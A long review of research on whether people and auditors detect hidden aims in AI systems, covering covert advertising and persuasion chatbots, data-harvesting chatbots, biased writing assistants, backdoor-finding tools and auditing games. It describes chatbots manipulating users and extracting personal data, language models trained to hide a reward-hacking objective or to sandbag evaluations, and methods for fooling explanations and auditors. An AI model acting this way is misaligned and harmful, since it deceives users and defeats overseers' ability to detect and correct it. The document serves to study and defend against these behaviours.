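Participants also wrote comments about their adviser, from which Sabour and colleagues conclude that users are unlikely to suspect hidden motives in advice about emotional problems. But open comments are a strict test because they count only the suspicions people volunteer, and few people volunteered any in the study of altered cat and dog pictures. Asking all participants, including the neutral group, directly about bias would have given both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.

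People can rate a chatbot more highly when it has a hidden aim. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), people who used a GPT-4o chatbot with hidden adverts found it more helpful and credible than people who used the same model without them. Each group had only about 30 people, so the difference is uncertain. Some participants took the links to advertised products as references, which may explain the higher ratings, and one said the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources".

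### Adverts inside ordinary answers

Tang and colleagues gave 179 people one of six chatbots, built from two models with three versions each. One version had no adverts, one worked products into its answers, and one did the same but had a "Sponsored" button. Participants used the chatbot for writing, planning and other tasks, and the products changed with the topic. Advertised products came up about eight times in an average conversation.

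Between 67% and 88% of participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant saw two online course providers in the answers and assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. Participants could notice a brand and still miss the advertising, because ordinary chatbots also mention well-known brands.

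The button did not help much. About half of the people who had it did not notice it, and at most four people clicked it. More people asked the chatbot itself about the adverts or told it to stop. Asking is a natural response, but it relies on a chatbot the user already suspects to answer honestly.

Once the researchers revealed the adverts, many participants called them manipulative or intrusive. One had found a sentence promoting the design tool Canva in a cover letter the chatbot wrote. A later article, *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), reports that many participants said the AI had affected their decisions. But the study did not give participants a choice between advertised and unadvertised products, so it cannot show how much the adverts changed what they would buy.

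### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The shop's software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot based on one of five leading models. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured.

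| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Perceived bias | Identification score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | about 12% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | about 10% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | at least 35% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

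The identification score is the share of the books a person named that were actually sponsored. Anyone who perceived no bias scored zero. The approximate figures in the third column follow from these scores and the paper's other results.

The two groups without persuasion provide a rough false-alarm rate. About one person in ten perceived bias when the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. Compared with that group, sensitivity ($d'$) was about 0.5 for open persuasion and 0.25 for hidden persuasion, where 0 means no ability to tell the difference. The true values may be slightly higher, because listing sponsored books first is a mild form of promotion. The main problem was that few people in the persuasion groups became suspicious. Most of those who did could name the right books, so they were not just guessing.

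In a study by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot tried to persuade them, 34 points more than when it only listed sponsored books first. Persuasion therefore changed the choices of at least 34% of participants, while 22% perceived bias. Even if everyone who perceived bias was also swayed, at least 12% of participants changed their choice without noticing. Salvi and colleagues compare the 61.2% with the much smaller share who noticed, and describe the gap as a wide zone of undetected manipulation. That somewhat overstates the manipulation, since many people would have chosen a sponsored book anyway.

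Telling the chatbot to hide its intent made it less persuasive as well as less noticeable. It described sponsored books in an average of 29 more words than other books, compared with 67 more for the open persuader, and it expressed fewer doubts about the alternatives than the open persuader did. Of the techniques the models used, raising doubts about other books was most strongly associated with shoppers choosing a sponsored one, followed by describing the other books flatly. Both techniques are hard to notice because a shopper cannot know how enthusiastically the chatbot would otherwise have described a book.

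Participants agreed not to look the books up elsewhere, which removed the most obvious check. But they had all told the recruitment platform that they would accept studies involving deception, so they may have been more suspicious than ordinary shoppers. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so the study shows that chatbots can redirect choices, but not that people ended up with worse books. When participants learned about the promotion, the share who preferred their book to a $1 bonus fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, and most of those who had preferred the book still did.

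### Chatbots that collect personal data

A chatbot's hidden aim may be to learn about the user rather than sell something. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots, each combining one of three openly available models with one of four sets of instructions. One set was harmless. The "direct" chatbots asked for personal information in every reply. The "user-benefits" chatbots answered the user's question before asking for information. The "reciprocal" chatbots also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

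The malicious chatbots collected significantly more personal information than the harmless ones. The reciprocal approach was the most effective, yet in many respects people considered the chatbots that used it hardly more of a privacy risk than the harmless ones. Larger models seemed to extract more information without changing people's impressions much.

In this attack, the user can see every question the chatbot asks, but not its purpose. A good conversationalist would also ask friendly questions about someone's family or job. An expression of sympathy gives such a question an innocent explanation, much as a brand's popularity explained its appearance in the advertising study.

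A rating of privacy risk is closer to a measure of detection than a rating of helpfulness is, and the ratings of the harmless chatbots provide a baseline. But a privacy rating does not show whether people recognised the chatbot's aim. Some may have noticed that a chatbot asked a lot of questions and thought little of it because they were in a university study. Others may have protected themselves by giving false answers. The findings are better evidence that people did not feel threatened than that they failed to notice the questions.

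### Writing assistants with an opinion

The influence of a writing assistant can be even harder to notice, because users adopt its suggestions as their own words. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant the researchers had set up to favour one side. Those people argued for that side more often, and their answers to a later survey also moved towards it. Most did not notice that the assistant was biased.

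Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later ran two larger experiments on several political and social issues, again with biased suggestions. Participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice the bias or its effect on them. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

People who feel in control of their writing may have no better evidence of that control than these participants had. Requarth (2026) describes a neuroscientist who uses AI feedback on grant proposals and does not worry about its influence because her "mind is active". Requarth points out that this is a feeling, not a record of how the feedback changed her work. A writer could keep drafts from before and after using the assistant, but still would not know which changes a neutral assistant would have suggested.

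Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that 86% of participants in a study by Anthropic followed Claude's advice, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had influenced their decisions. This suggests that asking people whether an AI influenced them will miss much of its influence. The 86% does not measure manipulation, however, because people can have good reasons to follow advice.

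### People who notice and still follow the advice

The bookshop experiment by Werner and colleagues suggests that noticing or naming a manipulation (recognition) does not reliably keep people from being moved by it (resistance). A detection rate may therefore not show how well people protect themselves.

The 528 participants talked to the assistant for up to ten minutes and then chose one of the two Murakami novels. The assistant promoted the first novel to a randomly chosen half of them and the second to the rest. Participants knew that the assistant served an imaginary seller who preferred to sell some books over others. Despite the paper's title, 61% correctly answered that the assistant had tried to influence them, almost three times the share in the sponsored book study. The seller's stated preference was a strong hint, and a £2 bonus for correct answers gave people a reason to think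 about the question.

Every assistant was biased, so the study has no false-alarm rate, and people might have said yes only because of the hint. But those who said yes also had to say which book the assistant had promoted, and 96% of them were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If each of them either knew the answer or guessed, about 93% knew, which is 57% of all participants.

Even so, they were significantly more likely to choose the book their assistant promoted. Reversing the direction of the steering changed the choice of about 36% of all participants. The effect seemed somewhat stronger among people who had not noticed the steering, but the evidence for this difference is weak ($p = 0.09$).

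Some participants who recognised the assistant's aim may still have had good reason to choose the book it promoted, since the two novels had similar prices and ratings and a seller's preference for a book does not make it worse. Others may have recognised the aim only when the researchers asked about it, after they had chosen. An assistant that pushed harder may also have been both easier to notice and more persuasive, which would hide any protection that noticing gave. The experiment therefore shows that people can recognise the aim and still be influenced, but it cannot show how much recognition helps them resist.

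The labelled chatbot in the eBook study provides a second test, because the researchers controlled who received the warning. The labels and warning raised the identification score from 18% to 35%, but the share who chose a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%. This fall was not statistically significant, but a modest benefit is quite possible, since the 95% confidence interval, without the paper's correction for multiple comparisons, runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The researchers also tested the two versions a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

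The low identification score is odd, since the shop had labelled the sponsored books on screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but did not connect them with what the chatbot said. A label shows only that somebody has paid to promote a book, not that the chatbot has exaggerated its merits or invented doubts about its competitors. Some participants may also have thought that openly labelled promotion did not count as bias.

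### Warnings that change choices but not flags

If labels on products do too little, a separate program could watch the conversation and warn the user when the chatbot tries to steer it. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built one with a cartoon dog that barks when the program detects a manipulative message. They tested it on 150 people, who planned a trip to Paris and then prepared a presentation about social media with a chatbot's help.

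Ten of the chatbot's 28 messages contained a manipulation, two of each of five kinds: flattering the user, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, introducing a subject the user had not raised, and encouraging something harmful. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative. After each manipulation, they also had to choose between two named options or decide whether to accept a suggestion.

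One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing about the five kinds of manipulation beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. The other two groups had no briefing but received a warning as soon as the program detected manipulation. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

| Group (30 people each) | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered suggestions followed |
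|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Immediate warning | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Immediate warning with a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Of the 150 participants, 120 (80%) flagged none of the ten manipulative messages. Flagging did not differ statistically significantly between the groups. Only the simple immediate warning significantly reduced how often people followed steered suggestions, by 18 points (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 28). Having to write a reply did not make the warning more effective, and may have made it less so.

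Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes. The results support this, but flags are a weak measure of recognition. Three of the five groups were not briefed on what counted as manipulation, and flagging a message took effort without benefiting the participant. People whose cartoon dog had just barked at a message had little reason to flag it too, since they already had the information.

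The survey at the end avoids this problem. People who had received simple warnings rated the presence of manipulation at 3.1 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for those without help, so the warnings apparently did not make them feel more manipulated. With 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small difference. The warnings may have led people to reconsider particular suggestions without drawing any general conclusion about the chatbot.

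Participants who were better at telling real news from false flagged slightly more messages ($r = 0.19$), but they followed about as many steered suggestions as everyone else. The paper also cites five earlier studies, with 7,286 people in total, in which training about emotional manipulation helped people identify it. The training improved their judgement of what was true only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

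People may follow a manipulative chatbot's suggestion because the suggestion is good. Participants flagged 14% of the messages in which the chatbot claimed human experiences, a higher share than for the other kinds, but followed 73% of the suggestions that came with them. A tourist who knows that a chatbot cannot remember the smell of a Paris bakery may still want to visit the bakery. People can follow ordinary advice just as often. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a trial with 6,474 people in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships. Without a group that received the same suggestions from a neutral chatbot, it is impossible to tell how much of the 71.7% follow rate was due to manipulation.

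The choice between two real hotels is more convincing, since one hotel had lower ratings and a higher price. The chatbot described that hotel warmly and gave the other only one plain sentence, but participants could check both on Google. Half of the participants without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who received the simple warning.

A warning could also work by making people reject suggestions in general. Participants made some choices after harmless messages too, which could have tested this, but the paper reports only the choices after manipulative ones. This matters because the program raised many false alarms. In the group with simple warnings, it missed an average of 1.3 of the ten planned manipulations and flagged about four of the other 18 messages. If the researchers' plan is taken as correct about which messages were manipulative, the hit rate was 87% and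 the false-alarm rate was 23%. About two thirds of the warnings were therefore correct, but at the same rates only about 4% would be correct if one message in 100 were manipulative.

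## Auditors who use explanations and visualisations of the model

People who use a chatbot see only its replies, but an auditor who has the whole model can also run software that turns the model's calculations into pictures, scores or text. This might reveal a backdoor that ordinary tests don't trigger. When 1,000 crowdworkers tested such software, they picked the right trigger out of eight options about half the time at best. In other experiments, explanations led people to trust a model that hardly anyone trusted after seeing how it actually worked.

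### Two kinds of aid

Attribution methods explain one decision at a time. The auditor gives the model an input, such as a photograph, and the method estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the model's answer. The result is usually a heat map. One method, occlusion, covers each part of the photograph in turn and records how the answer changes. If a backdoored model labels any photograph containing a fork as a cicada, a good heat map for a photograph of a dinner table would highlight the fork.

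However, the auditor needs a photograph with a fork in it. The backdoor is inactive on any other picture, so the heat map gives little sign of it. An auditor who has such a photograph might notice the wrong label without a heat map. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that methods relying on a dataset can only show how a model treats features that the dataset contains.

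Attribution methods often locate a trigger poorly even when it is in the picture. Casper and colleagues ran 16 of them on images with a trigger pasted in, and measured by computer how well each heat map matched the trigger's position. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using the model.

Feature synthesis works in the opposite direction. The auditor chooses an answer, such as "cicada", and the software builds an input that produces it. In a typical version, the software starts from an arbitrary image $x$ and repeatedly adjusts it to increase

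$$f_c(x) - \lambda R(x),$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the model's score for the label $c$, $R(x)$ is large for images that look like noise, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. If forks raise the cicada score, fork-like shapes may appear in the result, even if the auditor has never thought of forks. The images are often strange, so a person still has to work out what they show.

### Noticing that a model relies on the wrong thing

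The main human studies of attribution are about spurious cues, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. For example, a model may learn to diagnose arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray. A spurious cue works much like a trigger, though usually nobody planted it.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's labels and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. One model relied on the background instead of the dog.

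Most participants said that this model's heat maps had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected. Yet some still recommended it, and with three kinds of heat map its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. Participants more firmly rejected models that gave wrong labels, mostly because of the labels. This reliance on labels is discouraging for finding backdoors, since a backdoored model gives the right labels until the trigger appears. But most people can recognise some dog breeds, and Adebayo and colleagues note that participants might rely less on labels in a field they do not know.

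A second study tested whether a hint helps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They warned one group that the model might rely on spurious cues and did not warn the other. Some participants saw heat maps. Others saw concept scores, which measure how strongly a label depends on a concept the auditor names in advance, or the training examples that most influenced a decision. A control condition showed only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings on the same 1-to-5 scale.

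| Aid | Sound model, no hint | Flawed model, no hint | Sound model, hint | Flawed model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both concept scores and a hint rejected the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the aids works without a hint. Heat maps and concept scores may still have a weaker effect on their own, because people who had either aid but no hint rated the flawed model a point lower than the sound one. But a one-point gap may mean little, since people who had a hint but no aid rated the flawed model a point higher than the sound one.

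The combination that worked is hard to use against a backdoor because the auditor has to name the right concept first. In software tests on X-rays, the scores for ordinary medical concepts were similar whether or not the model relied on a hospital tag. Heat maps also produced false alarms by highlighting the tag even when the model did not use it. When the spurious cue was a slight blur in the background, both methods performed poorly even if the auditor knew about the blur.

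### Twelve planted backdoors and nine tools

Casper and colleagues tested feature synthesis on 12 backdoors, which they planted in an image classifier with 1,000 possible labels by poisoning a small part of its training data. Four backdoors responded to a patch pasted onto the image, such as a smiley face that made the model label the image "bullfrog". Four responded to a visual style, such as an image redrawn with the texture of jellybeans. The other four responded to an ordinary object in the scene, such as a fork, and worked on only 31% to 43% of images that contained the object.

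Nine tools each produced ten images for every backdoor. The researchers then surveyed 1,000 crowdworkers in ten groups of 100. Nine groups saw images from one tool each, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each backdoor, participants chose which of eight options the images most resembled, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options were similar to the right one in colour or meaning.

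| How the tool makes its images | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an image generator to make patches that change the model's answer | Two versions of robust feature-level adversaries | Among the best |
| Searches ordinary photographs for ones that affect the model like those patches | SNAFUE | Among the best |
| Maximises the label's score, using a small network to draw the image | Target-neuron visualisation (CPPN) | Among the best |
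| Draws images in the same way for internal units linked to the label | Inner-neuron visualisation (CPPN) | In between |
| Adjusts the pixels of a patch directly | Adversarial patch | In between |
| Builds images from wave patterns, for the label or for internal units | Two Fourier visualisations | No convincing success |
| Searches for a compact trigger that changes the answer | TABOR | No convincing success |
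| Shows the output of all nine | – | Best overall, but not by a significant margin |

With the best single tool, people were right 49% of the time. If everyone either recognised the trigger or guessed, they recognised it about 42% of the time. Results differed greatly between backdoors, and no tool succeeded with the four style triggers. If people only guessed on those four, they must have been right about 67% of the time on the other eight.

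Casper and colleagues also gave the survey to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP did worse than the crowdworkers, so the researchers still recommend human trials for comparing tools.

### How competitors found four secret triggers

The same classifier contained four more backdoors whose triggers the researchers kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which entrants could try to identify these triggers by any means, beat the 49% record with a new tool, or do both. Yun and colleagues set a new record in the crowdworker survey with an improved version of one of the image-generator tools, but style triggers remained hard to identify.

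The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, which made the model answer "lawn mower", "drum", "coho salmon" and "punching bag". Competitors knew the four labels and that the triggers were natural objects, but had no list of options. Five entries made 20 guesses, and 15 were right. Two entries identified all four triggers, two identified three, and one identified only the spoon.

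Nicolson found all four using words instead of pictures. The method, TextCAVs, starts with a long list of concepts written by a language model. For each concept, it finds the corresponding pattern of internal activity in the classifier and measures how much that pattern raises the score of the suspect label. It repeats this on a clean classifier and lists the concepts that have a much larger effect in the tampered one. "Carrot" stands out on this list because it should have no special connection with drums in a clean model.

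Yun and colleagues also found all four. They trained an image generator to make patches that push the classifier towards the suspect label, and compared the tampered classifier's predictions with a clean model's to help pick the most informative patches.

Both successful entries compared the suspect model with a clean one. The descriptions of the two entries that found three triggers don't mention doing this. Four entries are too few to show that the comparison explains the success, but it is plausible, because an auditor can use a clean model to see which associations are normal. As in code review, auditors can make the comparison only if they can get a clean version.

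### From eight options to an open search

The crowdworker survey shows that synthesised images can contain information about a trigger and that people without special training can use it. Finding a backdoor in a downloaded model would be harder, because the auditor would have no list of options and would not know which labels to examine. With ten images for each of this classifier's 1,000 labels, the auditor would have 10,000 images, only 160 of them for labels with a backdoor.

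The survey also did not include any clean labels. People might have seen forks or faces in the images for those too, so the 49% hit rate has no false-alarm rate to compare it with. Forced choices can also produce apparent successes. Casper and colleagues suspect this happened with TABOR, whose images were essentially noise but sometimes looked more like the right option than the wrong ones.

In one respect, though, the survey was harder than a real audit, because crowdworkers could not test their guesses. An auditor who suspects that forks are the trigger can run the model on 50 photographs with forks and count how many it labels "cicada". Ruling out a wrong guess would take only a few minutes, whereas a reviewer who suspects a line of code may need a long investigation to find out whether they are right. A tool that suggested ten objects could therefore be very useful even if only one were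 correct.

The results for the secret triggers are better evidence about open-ended discovery, since guessing could hardly produce 15 correct answers in 20. But the competitors were specialists, and most of them used tools they had designed themselves. They also knew that there were four backdoors and which labels to examine, so they did not have to decide whether the model contained a backdoor.

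The choice of triggers also limits what either test can show. Casper and colleagues chose triggers that the general public would recognise, but an attacker could use one that nobody could name, such as a slight warping of the whole picture. The failures with style triggers suggest that these tools would work poorly on such changes.

Research on the internals of newer image models also tends to start from a known trigger. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses knowledge of the trigger to locate a backdoor in the model's internal activity and remove it. The paper also proposes a simple check of the weights for signs of a backdoor, but leaves to future work the problem of finding the backdoor's direction without knowing the trigger.

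Another approach is to build models whose decisions pass through a limited set of recognisable concepts, which would give an auditor something closer to a list of options. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes six sessions in which computer science graduate students looked through such concepts and marked the spurious ones. The students knew what they were looking for, and six sessions are too few to estimate a detection rate. The approach also works only if the model's maker cooperates, and an attacker would have no reason to do so.

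### Explanations that make a bad model look good

The explanations discussed so far were meant to describe the model accurately. But the supplier of a malicious model may also supply the explanation, and can choose one that hides the problem.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. Law students had told them that such a model should use prior jail time and missed court dates but not race or gender. The researchers built a model that used race and gender and left out the other two. They then wrote three sets of simple rules that matched the model's predictions in 97% to 99% of cases. They showed each of 41 students either one set of rules or the model itself, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

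| What students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail time and missed court dates | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 70% |
| Explanation with jail time and missed court dates only | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

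The trick works because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race and gender, so rules based on those facts can produce nearly the same verdicts without mentioning race or gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can match a model's verdicts perfectly and still mislead people about what information the model uses.

Hiding a backdoor this way should be even easier. If a trigger appears in one input in 100,000, an explanation that leaves it out can still agree with the model 99.999% of the time. An auditor who checked the explanation against ordinary cases would find almost nothing wrong.

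Six more law students could explore the bail model interactively, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted it. The group is very small, but the result suggests that letting auditors ask their own questions helps. However, an auditor is more likely to think of asking about race or gender than about forks.

Attackers can also build models that produce misleading explanations in software the auditor runs independently. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that discriminate on real data but whose explanations look harmless in LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution tools. These tools explain a decision by making many altered copies of the input and recording the model's output for each. The copies often look unlike real data, so the model can detect them and return unbiased outputs. Slack and colleagues tested only the tools'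 explanations and did not measure whether people were misled.

### Accurate details can mislead too

Information that is accurate but irrelevant can also make people trust a bad model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everybody else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% it would have achieved by predicting that everyone would pass.

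All participants saw eight candidates' profiles and the model's predictions. One group saw little else, a second also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics plus charts of each candidate's scores and details of similar candidates. The information was all accurate, but none of it helped participants judge whether the model was fair, and the researchers deliberately left out measures that would have revealed its reliance on race and gender. The charts of grades and test scores may have led participants to think the model used those scores and grades.

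People with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with an average of 69.5% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. They also trusted it more than the group with the least information did. In that group, 12 of 28 people (43%) mentioned a problem with race or gender, the highest share of the three groups.

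Nobody in any group worked out the rule, and only three of the 83 gave a partly correct answer. The study had no fair model for comparison, so some of the 43% may have been expressing a general worry about AI and discrimination. The rule was also visible in the predictions, unlike a backdoor's rule. The results suggest that a supplier could discourage questions about a suspicious model just by publishing a lot of accurate information about it.

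### Asking the model to explain itself

Language models can explain their answers in words. These explanations may not give the real reasons, but they can still contain evidence of a backdoor. Liu and Zou (2026) tested this in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, using language models that classify texts, for example as positive or negative reviews. Their study had no human participants.

The method asks the model for a label and a short reason, and a program then measures how closely the words of the reason match the text. Suppose a hidden trigger makes a model call a hostile review positive. The review offers little support for that label, so the model's reason may mention praise that isn't there. The auditor first measures how well reasons match their texts on 256 clean examples, then flags any later input whose reason matches unusually badly.

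Running the check on live inputs avoids the main weakness of attribution, because the auditor does not have to find the trigger. The attacker supplies it when using the backdoor. The system can limit the damage by holding back flagged answers.

Liu and Zou tested the check with two models, five datasets and four kinds of attack. In 39 of the 40 combinations, fewer than 10% of triggered inputs received the attacker's label and passed the check. In the other, about half did. The false alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%. But if triggers were rare, most flags would still be false alarms that people would have to review.

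The method did much better than alternatives that asked the model to reason and then judged whether the reasoning fitted the answer. In many tests, those alternatives let nearly every attack through. A human reader might have the same trouble, since a fluent reason can fit a wrong label. Comparing each claim with the original text would be a better check, though slower.

An attacker who expects this defence can train the model to give well-matched reasons for its wrong answers. When Liu and Zou tested four such attacks on news articles, their check was roughly as good as guessing overall and clearly worse in one attack, where the reasons for triggered inputs tended to match the text better than honest reasons did. A more elaborate check, which makes the model quote its evidence and then tests whether the quotations support the label, restored some of the lost performance. But at a 10% false-alarm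 rate, between 46% and 63% of the attacks still succeeded. Liu and Zou call explanations "useful traces, not certificates", and recommend using the second check only to decide which inputs people should review.

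## Full audits of a model, by teams and by automated tools

A full audit combines several kinds of evidence about a model, while a heat map or a written explanation gives only one. Auditors question the model, test it on many tasks, examine its internals and search its training data if they can get it. In the best-known test of such audits, three of four teams found the model's hidden objective. In a harder test, a team with up to 240 working hours judged only two of five models correctly.

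### Four teams and one hidden objective

Both tests were auditing games, in which one team plants behaviour in a model and other teams try to find it. The first team knows what it planted, so it can score the auditors, which is impossible when auditing an ordinary model.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the first of these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to have a reward-hacking objective and keep it secret. Reward hacking means scoring well in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what the developers wanted. One symptom was that the model recommended bottled water too often, which a user might have noticed without guessing the objective behind it.

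*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams identified the objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into patterns, many of which correspond to recognisable topics.

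The result shows that a team can find a well-hidden objective, but it gives little information about how often teams would succeed. With three successes in four attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 30% to 95%. The result gives even less information about the value of access to the model, which differed between teams. If access made no difference and one team failed, there would still be a 25% chance that it was the team with the least access. Researchers would need about 20 teams with a given kind of access and 20 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 50% to 90%.

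Nobody is likely to run that experiment. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* calls it nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics, and a team that has learned the answer cannot play the same game again. The game also included no harmless models made to look suspicious, so it did not test whether the teams would have wrongly flagged one as malicious.

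### A game the auditors lost

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues added harmless models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during tests. A developer could train a model to sandbag so that it passes a safety evaluation and goes into use with too few safeguards.

The planting team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which imitated a weaker model's answers unless the input contained a kind of password. This is a backdoor in reverse, because the trigger turns on the model's normal performance. The other three were harmless, but the team had trained odd behaviours into two of them to mislead the auditors.

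The auditors, also three or four people, first had 160 hours of combined working time to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers used to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They then had another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models further. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

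| Model | What it was | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the auditors were confident that only one model, Cedar, was fit to deploy, but Cedar was a sandbagger. They had relied mainly on transcripts and prompts. Cedar's wrong answers looked like a weak model's genuine mistakes, while the harmless models' quirks looked suspicious. The probes would have led to somewhat better judgements, but they also reacted to the double negatives, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them.

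When the auditors trained Cedar further on a single correct answer, its performance rose sharply, which showed that it had been hiding an ability. They ran out of time before they could try this on the hacking challenges or on Yew. Taylor and colleagues later found that further training would probably have exposed Oak and cleared Yew, but they did that analysis after learning the answers, so it is weak evidence that the auditors could have won.

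The auditors' final score of two out of five is what they would have scored by accusing every model. Five models and one team are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the rules made the task harder in some ways. For example, the auditors could not compare the suspect models with each other or try to work out which public models they came from. Still, the result shows that harmless oddities can mislead a skilled team, much as they misled the people who reviewed model code.

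### Replacing the auditors with AI agents

An AI agent can play the same game hundreds of times without remembering the answer, so researchers can measure how much a tool helps. Anthropic gave an agent chat, data-search and interpretability tools and set it the game that the four human teams had played. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the training-data search helped most. However, Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated both figures.

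Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, with 56 models. Each was a version of the same 70-billion-parameter language model, trained to have one of 14 behaviours, and they used four combinations of training methods for each behaviour. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some models on examples of the behaviour and others on documents describing it, then trained all of them not to reveal it.

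An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows how some of the tools affected its success rate.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A helper model writes passages for the suspect model to continue | 58.0% |
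| A helper model sets up conversations in which the suspect model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model chooses the opening words of the suspect model's replies | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor that holds many test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

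Tools can make an auditor worse. The "honesty" adjustment often led models to report faults they did not have, which the agent then wasted time investigating. Agents that received Petri's reports explored less on their own. Tools also failed when the agent did not understand their output. Petri's reports described one model becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent mistook this for flattery.

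The agent's success also varied widely between behaviours. In ordinary chat, it reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, because these appear in many answers. The next table gives examples of behaviours for which a tool made a large difference. The last two rows cover only models that were trained on documents and given the weaker of two kinds of secrecy training.

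| Hidden behaviour | Ordinary chat | With another tool |
|---|---|---|
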